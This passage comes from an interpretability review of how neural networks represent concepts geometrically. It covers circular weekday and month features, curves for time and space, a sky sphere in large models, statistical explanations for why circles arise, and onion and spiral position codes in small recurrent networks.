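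A more serious limitation is that the indices are computed on planes instead of whole clusters. Suppose the network gave each weekday its own perpendicular axis, like the dog breeds. In the full space this is a mixture, because Thursday's coordinate is zero on six-sevenths of the inputs. Yet the seven points form a regular heptagon when projected onto a suitable plane, and in that plane the indices are the same as for a real circle. PCA would not favour that plane unless the data varied more along it than along others, so a clear circle in the leading components suggests that neighbouring days are closer together, but this evidence comes from PCA and the indices add nothing to it.

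Engels and colleagues found little else in the roughly 500 GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 Mistral clusters they examined. In Mistral, they found no other features that were both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They couldn't tell whether they had failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, whether most such features have more than two dimensions, whether their clustering was too weak, or whether few such features exist. Bhalla and colleagues lend some support to the clustering explanation by pointing out that directions belonging to the same manifold need not have similar angles.

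There is some support for the higher-dimensional explanation too. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in open models of around 100 billion parameters. In all but one, they decoded a map that passed leave-one-out tests, with typical errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A sphere needs three dimensions, so a search through planes could easily miss it. They believe the map is the first known example of a curved, high-dimensional irreducible feature. If so, two years of further work had added very few cases to the list.

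### Moving a weekday around its circle

A circle in a plot might be a by-product of training that the network never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts whose answers depend on the day or month, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Pairing each weekday with a shift of one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and the months give 144. The model's answer is the day or month it scores highest.

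| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing at random | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circular representations but does no better than chance at the arithmetic, so having them doesn't mean that a model can compute with them. The causal tests used only Mistral and Llama.

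Engels and colleagues took the activation at the token that names the day and reduced it to its top five principal components. They then trained a *circular probe*, a linear map P from those five numbers to two, to minimise

Σ ‖P W x − circle(α)‖², with circle(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).

W is the matrix that extracts the five components, and α is the number of the day. For months, 12 replaces 7.

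To change Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation within the probe's plane to Thursday's point on the circle. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, which removed all other information about the day at that token, including traces of Monday that could have interfered with the result. If the model then answers as though the prompt had said Thursday, the plane alone carries enough information to determine the answer.

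They ran 294 such swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, the swap worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day, especially for weekdays. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt, so later edits to the original token make little difference.

The circular swap usually also outperformed a swap of all five principal components. But the five-component swap left the rest of the old activation in place, so the circular swap may have done better only because there was less interference.

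The probe might also have created the circle itself, since it has five weights with which to fit seven target values for each coordinate. Engels and colleagues have good evidence against this. They repeated the experiment in layer 8 of Mistral using the plane found by SAE clustering, which had never been fitted to this task. The original probe put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits on average (odds of about 13 to 1), and the SAE plane put it ahead by 2.01 logits (about 7 to 1). When they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the original no longer favoured the new answer, while the SAE version still put it ahead by 2.32 logits, so the plane found without the task labels was the more robust of the two.

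### One circle or seven detectors?

These experiments provide strong evidence that the weekday plane affects the output, but weaker evidence that the model uses it as a single two-dimensional feature.

Engels and colleagues tried to answer this by moving the activation off the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral, they swept the radius from 0 to 2 and the angle through a full turn, and recorded the model's top answer at each point. They concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. But seven separate one-dimensional detectors would produce much the same pattern. If each detector scores a point by taking its dot product with one day's direction, doubling the radius doubles every score and leaves the highest-scoring day unchanged. The plane would divide into seven wedges, as it would if the model read off an angle.

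In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show how such detectors could come to lie on a circle. They trained a small autoencoder on lists of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia text, so each month was a yes-or-no feature. January appears alongside February and December more often than alongside August, and the autoencoder arranged the twelve months in a circle that reflects these correlations. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" aligned with the months they tend to appear with. Word statistics could therefore explain the position of "winter" in Mistral, so that position doesn't show that the model represents the time of year as a continuous variable.

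*Presence-coding* features record a yes or no, while *value-coding* features store a real number, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, that a linear readout can recover. Small networks trained on modular addition form value-coding circles even though no two inputs are correlated. A language model's weekday features could be of either kind. Engels and colleagues report that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours in Mistral, which favours a continuous value.

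Patching the day token also does not show how the model gets from the day to the answer. In the later layers of Mistral, Engels and colleagues removed the parts of the activation that they could predict from the starting day or the shift alone, and the remainder formed a clean circle for the answer. They took this as a hint that the model adds angles. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same kind of circle at the day token, adds in base 10 and then converts the sum back to a day. A successful swap is compatible with either method, because both use the starting day.

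A definition of irreducibility based on interventions would fit these questions better than a statistical one. Latitude and longitude could be statistically independent in a body of text, but a network that computes distances between cities would still need to combine them. Engels and colleagues sketch such a definition in an appendix. They call a subspace a *representation space* for a task if copying its contents from one prompt into another always makes the model give the first prompt's answer. The space is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular parts, each also a representation space, such that running the model on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together. They didn't make this their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, and they wanted a search that could find features nobody had thought to look for.

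## Which concepts form curves and surfaces, and why does training produce them?

Engels and colleagues found only a few circles when they searched without choosing the concepts first. Researchers who start with a concept and examine how a model arranges that concept's values have found many more shapes, though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Concept | Shape | Model | Strongest evidence |
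|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | Loop | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Moving the point on the loop changes the answer |
| Release years of songs, books and films | Bent line | Llama 2 7B | Adding a vector from the curve changes the year the model gives |
| Dates, times of day, durations | Loops, lines, clusters | Three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and some larger | Noise in the fitted subspace harms the answers |
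| Places in the United States | Curved sheet | Llama 2 7B | Linear readout on held-out places |
| Hues | Loop | An OpenAI text-embedding model | Leading principal components |
| Stars and constellations | Sphere | Six models of 32 to 235 billion parameters | Linear readout on held-out objects |
| Beliefs about a hidden state | Triangle | Small transformers trained on artificial sequences | Linear readout |
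| Nodes of a graph given in the prompt | Grid | Large language models | Leading principal components, with later interventions |
| Orientation of a curved edge | Loop | The image classifier InceptionV1 | Projection of the responses |

Networks also represent numbers on a helix and character counts along a curve. These two are interesting mainly for what the network computes with them.

### Maps of time and space

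*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) showed that linear probes can read the year of an event, or the latitude and longitude of a place, from a language model's activations. This is weak evidence about shape, because a probe for the year can succeed whether the years lie on a straight line, an arc, or any other curve that moves steadily in one direction.

Modell reused their data with a more flexible probe. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year z. Modell's probe instead finds the smooth function f(z) that a linear readout of the activation predicts best, then the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each function is one coordinate of the curve, and a second regression finds the corresponding direction in activation space.

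The data were 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. In layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the best-predicted function of time was almost the year itself, but several others were predictable too. When Modell rotated the top five to make each as concentrated as possible, they roughly picked out decades, and linear readouts explained 34 to 44% of their variance on held-out works. If the years lay on a straight line, linear readouts couldn't pick out decades, because every linear readout of a straight line rises or falls steadily. The top 32 functions of location, rotated the same way, often picked out single states.

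Modell tested the time curve by intervention, using the titles of 1,400 works. At the last token of each title, he added a large multiple of the curve's vector for a target year, then recorded how often the model gave a release date within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and was gone by layer 20. So the subspace affects the output, but this experiment doesn't show that the bends in the curve matter. He did not intervene on the map of places.

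### Colours, dates and the choice between shapes

Modell and colleagues gave sentences that each named a colour to an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole passage into one vector. After they removed the greyish and very bright colours and a few outliers, the remaining colours formed a loop in the first three principal components, in the order of the colour wheel. The filtering left hue as the main thing that varied, so the data could hardly have shown a filled disc or a solid. The days of the year also formed a loop in the same model. Nobody intervened on either loop, and an embedding model, unlike a chatbot, gives no answers that an intervention could change.

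People readily see circles in clouds of points, so it helps to compare how well different shapes fit. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) specified the distances that each candidate shape implies. For example, 31 December is close to 1 January on a circle but as far away as possible on a line. For each shape, they fitted a linear projection of the activations to three dimensions that matched those distances as closely as possible, then measured the mismatch on held-out activations.

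The prompts described three people who each did something at a different time, followed by a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The models' representations of dates, durations and times of day fitted intuitive shapes that were consistent across model families. The shape also changed with the question, even when the sentences before it stayed the same. Adding noise to the fitted subspace made the answers worse, while the same amount of noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect.

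The mismatch scores of the candidate shapes were often close, so Tiblias and colleagues used repeated cross-validation and significance tests to choose the best fit. They compared only seven shapes, so one they didn't test might fit better.

### A sphere of stars

The sky map that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found is the clearest case with more than two dimensions. They put each of 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Andromeda Galaxy, into 25 prompts about what lies nearby, such as "stargazers spot X right beside". None of the prompts mentioned coordinates. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the leading principal components of the activations to positions on a unit sphere. They left out one object at a time and predicted its position using a map fitted to the others.

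The best median errors are 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for a random guess. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the map places most objects roughly in the right constellation or the one next to it.

They also tested whether the models store a flat grid or a three-dimensional map. Star catalogues use a flat grid of coordinates, much like longitude and latitude, with a jump where 360 degrees meets 0. If the models had stored that grid, the distances between activations should have reflected the jump, but the coordinate with the jump got a weight of zero or less. A three-dimensional map would place more distant stars further from the centre. In the activations, distance from the centre had no consistent relationship with the distance to the star, and depended mostly on whether the object was a star or a constellation.

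Berdnikov and Liokumovich did no interventions, and it is unclear what the models use the sphere for. The map almost disappeared from the top eight components when the prompts asked about other things, such as an object's age or who discovered it. When asked directly, models that could reason before answering gave the coordinates of most stars to within one degree, which is far more accurate than the sphere. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, did about as well as the rest even though it barely had the sphere.

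### Beliefs, graphs and curve detectors

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a hidden state that changes at random. Suppose it has three states, A, B and C. At each step the current state emits its own letter with probability 0.8 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. The model then stays in that state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only the letters can't know the state but can hold a belief, which is a probability for each state.

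The belief starts at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). After the letter "a" and one possible move, Bayes' rule gives (0.66, 0.17, 0.17). Three probabilities that add up to 1 specify a point in a triangle, so every sequence of letters corresponds to a point, and each new letter moves the point. For some processes, the reachable points form a fractal.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from such processes. They found a linear map from the residual stream to the triangle that recovered the points, including the fractal pattern, even though the transformers only ever saw the letters.

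The triangle has a simpler interpretation in the example above, where the probability that state A's letter comes next is 0.1 + 0.7 × (the belief in A). It is a rescaled copy of the next-letter probabilities, which any good predictor must have in some form. Shai and colleagues argue that the recovered beliefs also carry information about the whole future, not only the next letter. Their evidence is a regression, which doesn't show whether the transformer uses the triangle to make its predictions.

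In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues found an unusual case where the shape can't come from training. They labelled the nodes of a grid with unrelated words and gave a language model a long random walk over the grid as its prompt. The activations for the words came to be arranged like the grid, although nothing in ordinary text puts those words next to each other. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) intervenes on geometries that include such in-context graphs.

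Image models also represent some features on curves. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a family of neurons called curve detectors, each of which responds most to curved edges at one orientation. Gorton (2024), in *Curve Detector Manifolds in InceptionV1*, found that their joint response traces a loop. Some loop is almost inevitable because, as an edge rotates, the activity passes from one detector to the next and returns to the first after a full turn. This requires only that similar orientations produce similar responses, and the leading explanation of the loops in language models depends on much the same condition.

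### How word statistics draw a circle

Words for nearby times and places tend to appear together in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this produces curves. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities, the relevant quantity is

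Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Mᵢⱼ is positive when words i and j appear together more often than chance would predict. If the word vectors have enough dimensions and M meets a technical condition, training makes the dot product of vectors i and j equal to Mᵢⱼ, so the co-occurrence statistics determine the geometry of the word vectors.

Karkada and colleagues say M has translation symmetry when it depends only on how far apart two values are, so that M is the same for January and March as for June and August. They prove that under this symmetry, each principal component of the vectors is a sine or cosine wave along the concept.

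Seven days with invented similarities show why. Let a day have similarity 1 with itself, 0.6 with its neighbours, 0.3 with days two apart and 0.1 with days three apart. The principal components come from the eigenvectors of this 7-by-7 table, meaning the patterns that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. Try a wave that completes k cycles a week, with the value cos(2πkj/7) on day j. Multiplying by the table replaces each day's value with a weighted sum over all the days. The two days at distance d from day j contribute together, and because cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, their contribution is a multiple of the original value on day j. The wave therefore comes back unchanged except for a factor of

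λₖ = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)].

The same is true of the sine wave, so every factor except the one for k = 0 occurs twice.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after removing the mean | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.43, twice | 72% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.32, twice | 16% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25, twice | 12% | 0.27 |

The wave with no cycles is the same for every day, so subtracting the mean removes it. The two leading components are then the cosine and sine of one cycle per week, and plotting them against each other gives a circle with the days in order. The other four components bend the loop out of that plane, which is why real weekday and month loops look like saddles in three dimensions.

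The circle depends on similarity decreasing with distance. If every pair of different days had a similarity of 0.3, the eigenvalues would be 2.8 once and 0.7 six times. Because those six are equal, no pair of components would stand out, and a two-dimensional plot would show no particular arrangement of the days.

Years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. The first component runs roughly from one end of the period to the other, and the second goes up and comes back down. Together they form an arch, which matches the U-shaped curves researchers had already found for the twentieth century. The sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a linear probe can read the year even if the model stores only waves and has no separate direction for "year". Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's error shrinks as it uses more components. The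 same argument applies to maps, with waves in two directions.

This explanation would also apply to the positions of stars in the sky. For points spread evenly over a sphere, whose similarity depends only on the angle between them, the simplest waves after the constant are the three coordinates x, y and z. If text mentions stars together mainly when they are close in the sky, we should expect a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich raise this explanation but do not test it.

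### Checking the explanation

Karkada and colleagues measured the statistics in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. M for two months, or for two years, decreased roughly exponentially with the time between them and depended little on their position in the calendar or in history. The curves predicted from this pattern closely matched the trained word vectors. Activations for months and years in the language model Gemma 2 2B had the same overall shapes, although the theorems don't cover transformers.

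Some concepts fit the pattern less well. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years aren't interchangeable with others. "May" sits off the month circle because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moved back towards the circle, layer by layer, when the prompt began "The month of the year is". For the US states, Gemma's largest component reflected how many tokens a name has, and Karkada and colleagues left that component out of the comparison. They also chose their model's two parameters by eye, so the match for states is qualitative.

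In their most surprising experiment, they removed the supposed cause of the circle by editing the table so that each pair of months appeared together exactly as often as chance would predict. The months still formed a circle in the right order in the 1,000-dimensional vectors computed from the edited table.

The circle survives because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Words like these keep the months in order even when the months carry no direct information about each other. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The vocabulary contains thousands of seasonal words, so the 144 edited entries hardly change the largest eigenvectors. Because the circle comes from the vocabulary as a whole, filtering a few sentences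 out of the training data would be unlikely to remove it.

### Limited space favours related directions

A second explanation starts from superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features in their toy networks tend to have perpendicular directions, or to lie side by side when there isn't room for perpendicular ones. They treated the overlap between directions mostly as noise that the network has to filter out.

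Prieto and colleagues showed that the overlap can help. When their Wikipedia autoencoder rebuilds the word list of a passage, it computes the value for "Christmas" by adding up contributions from every word in the passage, each weighted by the dot product of its direction with that of "Christmas". If "December" is present, "Christmas" probably is too, so a positive contribution from "December" is useful. In an extreme case, the autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, most of its reconstructed value came from the words around it, and the reconstruction was better in 81% of the passages that contained it.

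Arranging features by correlation also needs smaller weights. Filtering out the noise requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Projecting onto the leading principal components instead reduces the sum to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is ten times smaller, so weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favors this arrangement.

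This explanation predicts that the circle will disappear when the autoencoder has enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues tested this with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder reproduced the ring. With six to ten, it put the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In the Wikipedia version, the months lost their circular order as the autoencoder grew, but the Roman numerals from I to X were still in sequence at the same size.

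Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts instead that the circle stays in a word embedding model with plenty of dimensions, because the dot products match the statistics exactly. Both predictions are correct for the models they describe, because the training goals differ. An autoencoder has to recover each word separately and does best with perpendicular directions, while a word embedding model has to reproduce the similarities between words. A language model has a different goal, predicting the next token, and it isn't obvious which prediction applies to a very wide one.

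### Does distance along the curve mean anything?

A third account describes what the geometry measures, regardless of what produced it. Modell and colleagues assume that a continuous, one-to-one map takes a concept's values to unit vectors. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a smooth decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

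The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which is about −2g′(0)d² for small d. Every short step along the concept is therefore scaled by the same factor, √(−2g′(0)), on the curve. Adding up the steps gives their theorem that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths along the concept.

Straight-line distances can hide this completely. In the six-dimensional weekday loop described earlier, every pair of days is 1.53 apart in a straight line, but the distance along the loop is 1.94 between neighbouring days and 5.8 between days three apart. The seven days alone aren't enough to measure distance along the loop, because that requires points between them.

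They tested this by joining each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest path through the resulting network. For the days of the year, path length and time difference had a correlation of 0.97. For colours, the fit was only weakly plausible. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the points were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. Replacing the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is GPT-2's release year, raised the correlation to 0.99. They chose that formula after the plain difference in years failed to fit, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it in advance.

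The logarithmic scale is hard to reconcile with translation symmetry. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910, but Karkada and colleagues found that the year statistics depend mainly on the gap between years. The two groups used different models and different methods to extract the curves, and neither tested the other's prediction on its own data.

If similarity falls off exponentially with the distance d between two values, as Karkada and colleagues found, the curve has no definite length. The squared straight-line distance between the representations of nearby values is then proportional to d instead of d², so measuring a stretch of the curve in 100 times as many steps makes it 10 times as long. Keeping only the slowest waves, which are smooth, removes the problem. That may be why Modell and colleagues usually had to project onto a few components before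 the distances made sense, although they suspected that the discarded components also contained real structure.

### Why a circle is weak evidence of use

Word embedding models represent the months in a circle, even though they have no later layers that could use it. Text statistics are enough to produce the circle, so finding it in the leading components of a language model doesn't show that the model computes with it.

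A network could easily learn to use a layout that came from the statistics of its training data, and Karkada and colleagues expect that this happens. The weekday swaps in Mistral and Llama changed the models' answers, which suggests that these models do use the layout.

A task can also produce geometry without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe placed held-out cities on it with an R² of 0.98. The network also depends on this map. Removing it lowered the accuracy from 98% to 22%, while replacing everything outside the map's subspace with its average lowered it only to 93%.

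Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by checking whether the features occur together in the data. That works for the cities, but less well for months in a language model, because months are correlated in text and the model also has to reason about dates. Interventions are a more direct test. For the sky sphere, one could move Betelgeuse's activation to the position of a star on the other side of the sky and see whether the model's output lists different neighbouring stars.

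## What are onion representations, and do they occur outside small recurrent networks?

In an onion representation, positions share the same directions and differ in magnitude, so no position has its own flat subspace for a researcher to find and edit. Each loop and surface described so far does fit inside such a subspace.

Csordás and colleagues found this code in recurrent networks called gated recurrent units (GRUs). They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. A special token marked the end of the input, after which the network had to reproduce the sequence from memory. At each step of the repetition, the network received its own previous output as input.

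When the input ends, the state vector must record which token was in each position, because the network has no other memory. Csordás and colleagues proposed three hypotheses in turn about how the vector stores this information.

### Searching for subspaces

Their first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested it with a variant of *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Earlier methods tried out possible locations one by one and assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. DAS uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation space, so it can find a variable that is spread over many neurons. For the repeat task, it works as follows:

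1. Run the network on a base sequence, such as "X d Y c", and on a source sequence, such as "b 4 a 1".
2. Rotate both state vectors.
3. In the base state, replace the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 with those from the source.
4. Rotate back and let the network repeat the sequence. If the hypothesis is right, it should output "b d a c".

Training adjusts the rotation and leaves the network unchanged. In ordinary DAS, as Lee and colleagues note, the researcher chooses the size of the subspace in advance. Csordás and colleagues also let training decide which coordinates belong to which position, because a network might use more coordinates for the first token, which is always present. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) observes that users of DAS take a rotation with low error as sufficient evidence for their hypothesis. Failure to find such a rotation is harder to interpret, because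 training might miss a subspace that exists.

Their second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its own last output as input could find the stored pair that begins with that token and output the other one, though sequences with repeated tokens would need some further mechanism. A network with a subspace for each position would also pass the test for pairs, so failing it counts against both hypotheses.

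| Numbers in the state | Sequences repeated correctly | Swap of position subspaces | Swap of pair subspaces | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The largest networks have a separate subspace for each position, and a hypothesis based on pairs explains the network with 256 units. Neither hypothesis explains how the networks with 48 and 64 units do the task.

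### Writing each token more faintly

The clue came from the gates that control how a GRU updates its state:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ.

Here uₜ is the new content, ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and each gate in zₜ is a number between 0 and 1. In the network with 1,024 units, different gates closed abruptly at different positions. Each closure froze one coordinate, which left a separate part of the state for each position. In the network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so the network stored each token at a smaller magnitude than the one before.

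As a toy example, suppose tokens a and b have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network adds the first token in a sequence at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1.

| Sequence | State | First coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| aa | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| ab | (1, 0.1) | 1.0 |
| ba | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 |
| bb | (0, 1.1) | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the first coordinate identifies the first token, but no single threshold identifies the second, because it alternates between b and a as the coordinate rises from 0 to 1.1. The second coordinate doesn't help. The two coordinates always add up to 1.1, so all four states lie on a line. DAS fails too, because the states differ along only one direction and a swap therefore replaces both tokens or neither.

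The network can still recover the second token by removing the first. The larger coordinate shows that the first token of ab is a. Subtracting a leaves (0, 0.1), where b is now the larger coordinate. For aa, the same subtraction leaves (0.1, 0). The network receives each token it outputs as input, and this determines what it subtracts next.

The procedure extends to longer sequences. Csordás and colleagues built a simple model in which each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous one's. The scales of all later tokens then add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67 times the current token's scale, so the current token always dominates. This is guaranteed only if the ratio is below 0.5. The ninth token's scale is only 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how much the code can hold. Even so, the GRUs easily learned such codes with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant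 digits, perhaps because many coordinates store redundant copies.

An onion code helps a small network because it requires fewer directions. With a separate direction for each combination of token and position, the network would have to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 directions in a 64-dimensional space, whereas an onion code needs only 30. The state is still a sum of token vectors, so the addition part of Olah's arithmetic claim holds, but the scaling part does not.

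### Replacing one layer of the onion

To test the onion hypothesis causally, Csordás and colleagues replaced the token at position j by adding a scaled difference between two token vectors:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b.

Training updated the token vectors E and the scaling parameters g, γ, β and b while the GRU stayed frozen. In the toy case, changing ab to aa means adding 0.1 × (a − b) = (0.1, −0.1), which gives the correct state, (1.1, 0).

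With 64 units, this edit produced the intended sequence 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the best linear swap. Fixing γ and β at 1, which prevents the scale from decaying, reduced accuracy to 21%.

The onion edit also has a 94% success rate at 1,024 units, where the networks demonstrably have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the formula can imitate these networks' gates too, because each of its parameters has a separate value for every coordinate. So a successful onion edit doesn't by itself show that a network uses an onion code. At 64 units, the case for an onion code depends on the onion edit succeeding where the linear swaps fail.

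Csordás and colleagues strengthened this case with a control, training GRUs that received blank inputs while repeating the sequence and so had no feedback about what to subtract. In these networks, at 64 units, swapping pair subspaces worked 95% of the time and the onion edit only 41%. DAS can therefore find such subspaces in a network this small when they exist.

Because the edit uses a separate value for each coordinate, it can also change a token's direction. For example, it could shrink the vector (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.1), which points 34 degrees away from the original. So the results show that the scale matters, but not that it is the only thing that changes with position.

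### Why ordinary probes miss the sequence

A researcher relying on standard probes would have concluded that the 64-unit network remembered almost nothing. Csordás and colleagues trained probes to read the whole sequence at once from the network's final state. A linear probe reached 1% accuracy and a small non-linear network reached 4%, compared with 89% and 95% on the control networks without feedback.

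They then built a probe that works like the network. The probe identifies the strongest token, subtracts that token's vector at the scale for its position, and repeats. It recovered the sequences with 97 to 98% accuracy.

Their conclusion that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion code is stronger than their evidence. Their successful probe uses only the final state and generates its own feedback, so the whole probe is a complicated non-linear function of that state. The experiments show only that the general-purpose probes they trained failed to learn this function. The successful probe also scored 96% on the 64-unit control networks and 100% on the large GRUs, so you can't tell from a high score which code a network uses.

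### From an onion to a spiral

Networks are not usually trained on random tokens. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for onion codes in a network trained on real words. The network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with two state vectors), had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). It could also repeat 97% of invented but English-sounding words.

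They measured each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the state before it from the state after it. These contributions got shorter through the word, as the onion hypothesis predicts. In untrained networks of the same design their length stayed flat, so training must have produced the decay. But the directions did not fit the hypothesis, because the same phoneme's contributions pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions and were nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

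Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a *spiral* code, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and turns by a constant angle from one position to the next. For example, if a vector starts at (1, 0), halves at each step and turns by 60 degrees, it moves to (0.25, 0.43) and then to (−0.13, 0.22). The actual state has 256 coordinates, which the spiral formula groups into 128 pairs, each with its own turning angle.

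They compared the codes by editing one phoneme and checking whether the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Edit | Position subspaces | Pair subspaces | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to altered word | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Altered word to real word | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Real word to real word | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The altered words were made by replacing a phoneme at random, so many of them could not be English. The spiral edit's advantage over the onion edit is clearest on those words, mostly from the fourth position onwards, where shrinking alone leaves little difference between positions. When both words are real, the two edits perform almost equally well.

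The spiral formula's advantage doesn't come from extra parameters, since it has fewer than the onion formula. Adding rotation to a scale that only shrinks raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the original onion formula, which already allows some change of direction, lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62.

The exact shape is less certain. The measured directions change with position, but a steady spiral is only one way to describe that change. A scale that changed linearly with position did as well as one that decayed exponentially (0.66 against 0.65), so the edits don't confirm the exponential decay. Using different starting values for the phoneme vectors also changed the spiral's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.81, about as much as the gap between the spiral and the onion. All of these results come from one trained network.

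A spiral code with no rotation is an onion code, and one with enough rotation would give each position its own directions, as in the large GRUs. Onion codes and separate subspaces may therefore be two ends of a continuum, and larger networks may rotate their vectors more. Momeni and colleagues propose checking whether the rotation angle grows with network size but have not yet done so.

### The same problem in larger models

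In cognitive science, the binding problem is how to keep track of which item goes in which place. A general solution is the *tensor product representation*, which gives each item a vector f and each place a vector r. Multiplying every coordinate of f by every coordinate of r gives a matrix for each item in its place, and the sum of these matrices represents the sequence. A linear readout can recover every item exactly if the place vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

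Momeni and colleagues describe onion and spiral codes as compressed versions of this scheme, because these codes multiply only matching coordinates. This also helps explain why linear methods fail on an onion. In the toy case, the place vectors are the numbers 1 and 0.1, so one is a multiple of the other.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that tensor products closely approximate the representations in small networks and in seven large language models. When they replaced a network's representations with these approximations, its behaviour changed little. They could also edit a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. So language models seem to bind words to places systematically. But the tensor product formula allows place vectors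 to be parallel or independent, so a good fit doesn't show that any of these models uses magnitude to distinguish places.

### Recordings from human auditory cortex

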